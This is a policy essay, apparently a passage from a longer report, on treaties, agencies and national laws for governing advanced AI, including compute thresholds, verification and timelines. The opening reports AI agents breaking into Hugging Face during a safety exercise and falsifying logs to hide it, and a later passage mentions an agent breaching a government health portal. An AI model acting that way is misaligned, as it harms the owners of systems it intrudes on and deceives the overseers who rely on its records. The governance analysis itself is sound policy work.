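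That report examined an incident from the summer of 2026. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it happened while a company was testing its systems, so rules that apply only once a product goes on sale would have come too late.

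### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention, open for signature since September 2024, is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Any state can join with unanimous approval, according to LexBlog.

Parties must apply the convention to their public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, according to the text on the legal site Lagen.nu, Article 3 only requires each party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and to declare how it will do so. The European Union has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies through its AI Act, but another party could choose much weaker measures.

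The convention also has large exemptions. The European Commission (2025) lists national security, national defence, and research and development on systems not yet available for use. Research is still covered if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a lawyer could plausibly argue that the convention covers a test in which agents might break into other people's computers. It would be much harder to argue that it covers a company training a dangerous model and keeping it on its own premises. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions to limit the convention's effectiveness.

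The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 20 states and the European Union as signatories (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the EU had ratified the convention, in May 2026. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed, but China, India and Russia have not.

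Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article based partly on the work of the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, gives some reasons for the delay. Domestic approval takes time, and a government gets credit for supporting the treaty as soon as it signs. Ratification would also create a conference of the parties, which would start to interpret the convention and monitor how governments carry it out.

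### Panels, promises and a hotline

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss how to respond. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the first dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can make binding rules. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create them, told Stokel-Walker that governments can review the two bodies' mandates only in 2027 or 2028, although any UN member can propose a resolution sooner.

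According to The Brussels Times, US President Trump brought together several technology executives in September 2026, and they signed an accord that relies mainly on self-regulation. The accord is voluntary, so a company that stopped following it would break no law.

The same month, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

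The channel may take time to become useful. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree which incidents to report to each other. Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's lower threshold would give more warning but also produce many more reports, some revealing commercial or military secrets.

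| Function | What existed in late 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limit or license development | EU and national rules; voluntary promises by companies | A binding international rule |
| Monitor | The UN panel; national AI safety institutes | An international body with a right of access to companies |
| Verify | Nothing at international level | Agreed tests and inspections |
| Enforce | Regulators, each within its own market | Any cost to a state that lets a dangerous project continue |
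| Respond | The US–China channel, still being set up | Agreed triggers, and a plan that includes other countries |

Customary law does not fill these gaps. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, and it could argue that the United States failed in its duty to take proper care to prevent this. But lawyers developed that duty mainly for pollution, so Australia would have to persuade a court with jurisdiction over the United States that the duty extends to software.

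### Extending an existing treaty or agency

A protocol to the Council of Europe convention could regulate the development of advanced AI directly, because its drafters could omit the exemption for research. They could also set a low threshold for entry into force. Military projects would be harder to include, since the Council's statute excludes national defence. The larger obstacle is that China has shown little sign of wanting to join a safety agreement run by a European human rights organisation, and a single objection could block it from joining. A protocol could still help European countries agree on how companies should test their systems, but it would not control the hazard.

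Almost every state, including the United States and China, belongs to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets technical standards for communications networks. Its head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, argues that standards can turn broad commitments on AI safety into practical requirements. In July 2026 the agency launched a commission on AI with more than 40 founding members, including people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. ITU could sensibly develop a common format for reporting AI incidents, and member states could give it that task without ratifying anything.

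ITU would be much less suitable for enforcing limits. Its standards are normally voluntary, it has no inspectors, and it knows more about networks than about dangerous behaviour in AI models. Its members also split in 2012 over the telecommunication regulations, a less sensitive subject than limits on AI.

People often mention the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model because it has inspectors. But its right to inspect comes from agreements with individual states about nuclear material. To inspect data centres, it would need an equivalent agreement on AI, which would amount to a new treaty.

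The weapons treaties apply only to certain uses of AI. The biological and chemical weapons conventions already prohibit these weapons, including those designed with the help of AI. But neither the conventions nor a future protocol on autonomous weapons would restrict a company that trains a general-purpose system for peaceful purposes.

### Proposals for a new treaty

A treaty on AI development has to define which systems it covers. Most proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Compute also depends on specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so it is easier to monitor than software.

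Researchers disagree about where to set the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose a systemic risk, so most of the treaty proposals would cover many more models than European law does. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the compute used in initial training or to include what developers use later to improve and run a model.

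Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid framework convention that has a wide scope but imposes specific duties only where states already agree. In late 2026, reporting serious incidents was the best candidate for such a duty, because both the United States and China had accepted the idea in principle.

Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggested a different framework convention in 2024, with a protocol on safety. Its restrictions would depend on a system's level of risk. According to Scholefield and colleagues, only a joint international laboratory could develop systems whose risk exceeded a "tolerable" level, and nobody could develop systems above an "unacceptable" level until adequate means of controlling them existed. A risk threshold targets the danger directly, whereas a compute threshold is only a rough substitute. But someone would have to judge a system's risk before it was built.

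Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Development above a compute threshold would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's management and information security. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. Otherwise, companies could continue development, which would make the treaty easier to accept than a ban.

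The treaty would depend heavily on the quality of the audits, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing AI models is an immature science. Small changes to a question's wording can alter the results, and testers cannot anticipate every dangerous ability. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

The strictness of a conditional treaty would therefore depend largely on who has the burden of proof, and its drafters would need to settle this in the text. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends tests designed to convince them, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts to make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil argue that developers should have to provide evidence of safety. With present methods, the first approach might lead to very few pauses, while the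 second could stop nearly all development above the threshold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, published the most restrictive of these proposals in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training AI models with more than 10²⁴ operations and prohibit some kinds of AI research. Governments would track AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors into monitored facilities. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the halt would last until people knew how to develop more powerful systems safely.

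Singapore's proposal is the only one of the five to come from a government, and it is much less detailed than the others. On 26 September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", as Garekar reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). He also suggested that a new institution might do for AI some of what ITU and the atomic energy agency do in their own fields. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given great-power rivalry and the money at stake.

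| Proposal | Trigger | Main duties | Verification | Intended parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Maas's hybrid convention | None fixed; wide scope | General principles, plus specific duties where states agree | Mechanisms for the specific duties | All states |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues' convention and protocol | Level of risk | Move risky development to a joint laboratory; prohibit the riskiest | Assessment of each system's risk | Global |
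| Conditional AI safety treaty | Training compute | Undergo audits; pause if the risks are unacceptable | A network of AI safety institutes | States, through their national institutes |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Training compute and size of chip cluster | Stop larger training runs and some research | Chip tracking and monitored facilities | A coalition led by the United States and China |
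| Singapore's UN convention | Not specified | Not specified; the speech called for testing and clear limits | Possibly a new institution | All UN members |

### What governments want

Many governments want some form of international control. In September 2026, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, calling for binding international oversight of the most advanced models. Turkey's president asked for a common legal framework. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted a single set of global principles and standards, and planned to make AI the main focus of his country's 2027 G20 presidency.

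Trump rejected this approach in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and he compared those who warn about AI with those who warn about climate change. Yet three days later his government announced the talks and incident channel with China. His administration evidently objects more to a global authority than to a direct arrangement with its main rival.

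Renata Dwan, who worked on the UN's 2024 digital compact, told Goldberg that some developing countries suspected rich countries would use safety as a reason to deny them the technology. They saw nuclear non-proliferation in much the same way. She thinks more governments now accept that they need to discuss safety. A treaty would probably still have to offer developing countries money and access to the technology, as the ozone treaty did.

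On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, António Guterres called on states to develop "within the next year a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risk, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework would have independent oversight. But at the end of the summit he asked states only to begin discussions, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

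Guterres asked for compatible national approaches, not one model for every country. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, and no named donors for the US$3 billion fund he proposed to help poorer countries. He leaves office at the end of December. States could plausibly agree on a non-binding framework within a year, but a binding treaty in that time would be exceptional, especially one with inspections.

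### The case for relying on national law

Some people who want stricter control of AI would start with national law. The few governments that host the leading companies could license them without waiting for anyone else. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Stokel-Walker that countries should deal with AI nationally wherever they can. The UN could then concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting incidents and sharing information about them.

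In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) asks every country to license AI companies before they develop or release systems, and to make executives criminally liable for significant harm. He also wants countries to halt the most dangerous work, particularly on systems that improve themselves, and to keep companies out of their markets if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence.

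Countries have some influence over foreign AI companies that want to sell in their markets. Emmanuel Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government have signed, before selling their products. This could work well for systems that companies want to sell abroad. It would have less effect on systems that companies keep for their own research or that governments use for military purposes, which could be among the most dangerous.

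Scholefield and colleagues give three reasons for wanting international agreements as well. Chips come from a global supply chain, so checking compliance requires cooperation. The harm can cross borders. And governments that compete with one another may neglect safety. The last reason is the most persuasive, because even a government that wanted strict licensing might relax it if it thought a rival was catching up, and it cannot use a national law to get assurance about what the rival is doing.

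International rules on advanced AI would depend on national laws. An agreement to report incidents would achieve very little if companies had no duty to tell their own governments about them, and a limit on training would need national regulators to apply it. Governments that want a treaty should therefore pass these laws now. The same laws would also benefit governments that doubt they need a treaty.

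### Whether few or many states are pivotal

No existing treaty or agency can both limit AI development and verify the limit, so the criteria favour a new treaty for those functions. It is less clear what kind of treaty they favour, partly because analysts disagree about how many states are pivotal.

If the danger comes mainly from the largest training projects, few states are pivotal. The United States and China matter most, along with the countries that make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A small agreement would then be enough at first, as it was for fishing in the central Arctic. The drafters would need a way to bring in Taiwan's chip industry, since most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state.

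A treaty among a small group of states would become less adequate as training became more efficient. Suppose developers need half as much compute each year to train a model of a given ability. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over three years, and many more countries and companies could afford it. Anyone can also copy a model once its developer has published it. If such models are dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, nearly every state could eventually become pivotal, and a treaty between two or ten of them would not be enough.

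Dangerous AI systems might exist in two countries at first and in fifty a few years later. This favours an agreement that begins with the few states that can build the newest systems, but is open to others from the start and plans for wider membership. A UN framework convention could develop in parallel and deal with access, money and help for national regulators. The smaller agreement should not wait for it, because UN negotiators would have many more subjects to settle.

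An agreement that left out either the United States or China would do much less. Other states could still use it to set standards for their own markets, but both countries would be free to continue the most dangerous work. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-Chinese relations allow. If he is right, a narrow agreement on incidents is more realistic for now than limits on training.

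### Whether anyone could verify compliance

Verifying how much compute a company uses is probably easier than verifying that its model is safe. Large data centres need a lot of electricity and are difficult to hide, and governments could keep records of who buys advanced chips. But inspectors who counted the chips would not know what the company was doing with them, because the same equipment can be used to train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers. To tell these uses apart, inspectors would need access to records or monitoring devices, and companies and armed forces would worry about their secrets.

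Developers might also spread training over several smaller sites or find methods that need less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft tries to deal with this by monitoring even quite small clusters and restricting research into more efficient methods. That would make evasion harder, but research can be done on a few computers or a whiteboard, so it is much more difficult to monitor than a data centre. Restricting it would also require governments to supervise a large part of computer science.

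If states can verify compute reliably, they could accept a limit on training without trusting one another. If they cannot, the better choice is an agreement that is still useful when some states cheat. Incident reporting is a good example, because a government's warning helps others even if that government has concealed earlier incidents. Two rivals could also test inspection methods on a few civilian data centres before relying on them in a treaty.

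Drafters have to weigh ease of verification against accuracy. A threshold based on compute is simpler to check but covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. A threshold based on risk would be more accurate if testers could measure the risk, but often they cannot yet. A treaty could start with compute and add tests for specific dangerous abilities as the science improves.

### How much time there is

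Treaty-making has been slow compared with progress in AI. In 2019 the Council of Europe set up an expert group to consider a treaty on AI, and seven years later the resulting convention was still not in force. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks by the time a skilled person would need to do them. In 2025 it found that the length of task leading systems could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, growing from a few seconds to about an hour. Its later estimates show an even faster pace. Task length does not measure danger directly, and the trend may not last, but a treaty written for today's systems could easily be out of date when it takes effect.

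A fixed threshold would become outdated especially quickly. Miotti and Wasil propose a threshold that governments would review at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler think revisions might be necessary every couple of months. The drafters should therefore put the threshold in an annex that a technical committee can change by vote.

The best route also depends on how soon a catastrophe could happen. If states have fifteen years, they have time to negotiate a framework convention and several protocols. If they have five, even an agreement as quick as the 2024 health amendments would protect them for less than two years, because those amendments took more than three years to go from the decision to negotiate to entry into force. If they have two or three, they will have to rely mostly on national law, decisions by existing bodies and agreements that take effect on signature.

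The Vienna Convention allows states to agree that signature alone will bind them. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1971, when they agreed to tell each other at once about an accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation. The agreement entered into force the day they signed it. The United States and China could do the same for AI incidents, since they have already agreed to create a channel for them. Other countries would want to receive the warnings too, because an AI agent that escapes control can break into computers anywhere.

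Limits on training have no such quick route, because the American government opposes any global scheme and neither country has offered to restrict its own companies. These limits therefore currently fail the test of whether the pivotal states would join. A new government or a serious accident could change that suddenly, as Chernobyl did for nuclear safety. Supporters could prepare by drafting the text, testing verification methods and persuading governments to adopt compatible licensing laws. Negotiators might then agree on inspections in months rather than years.
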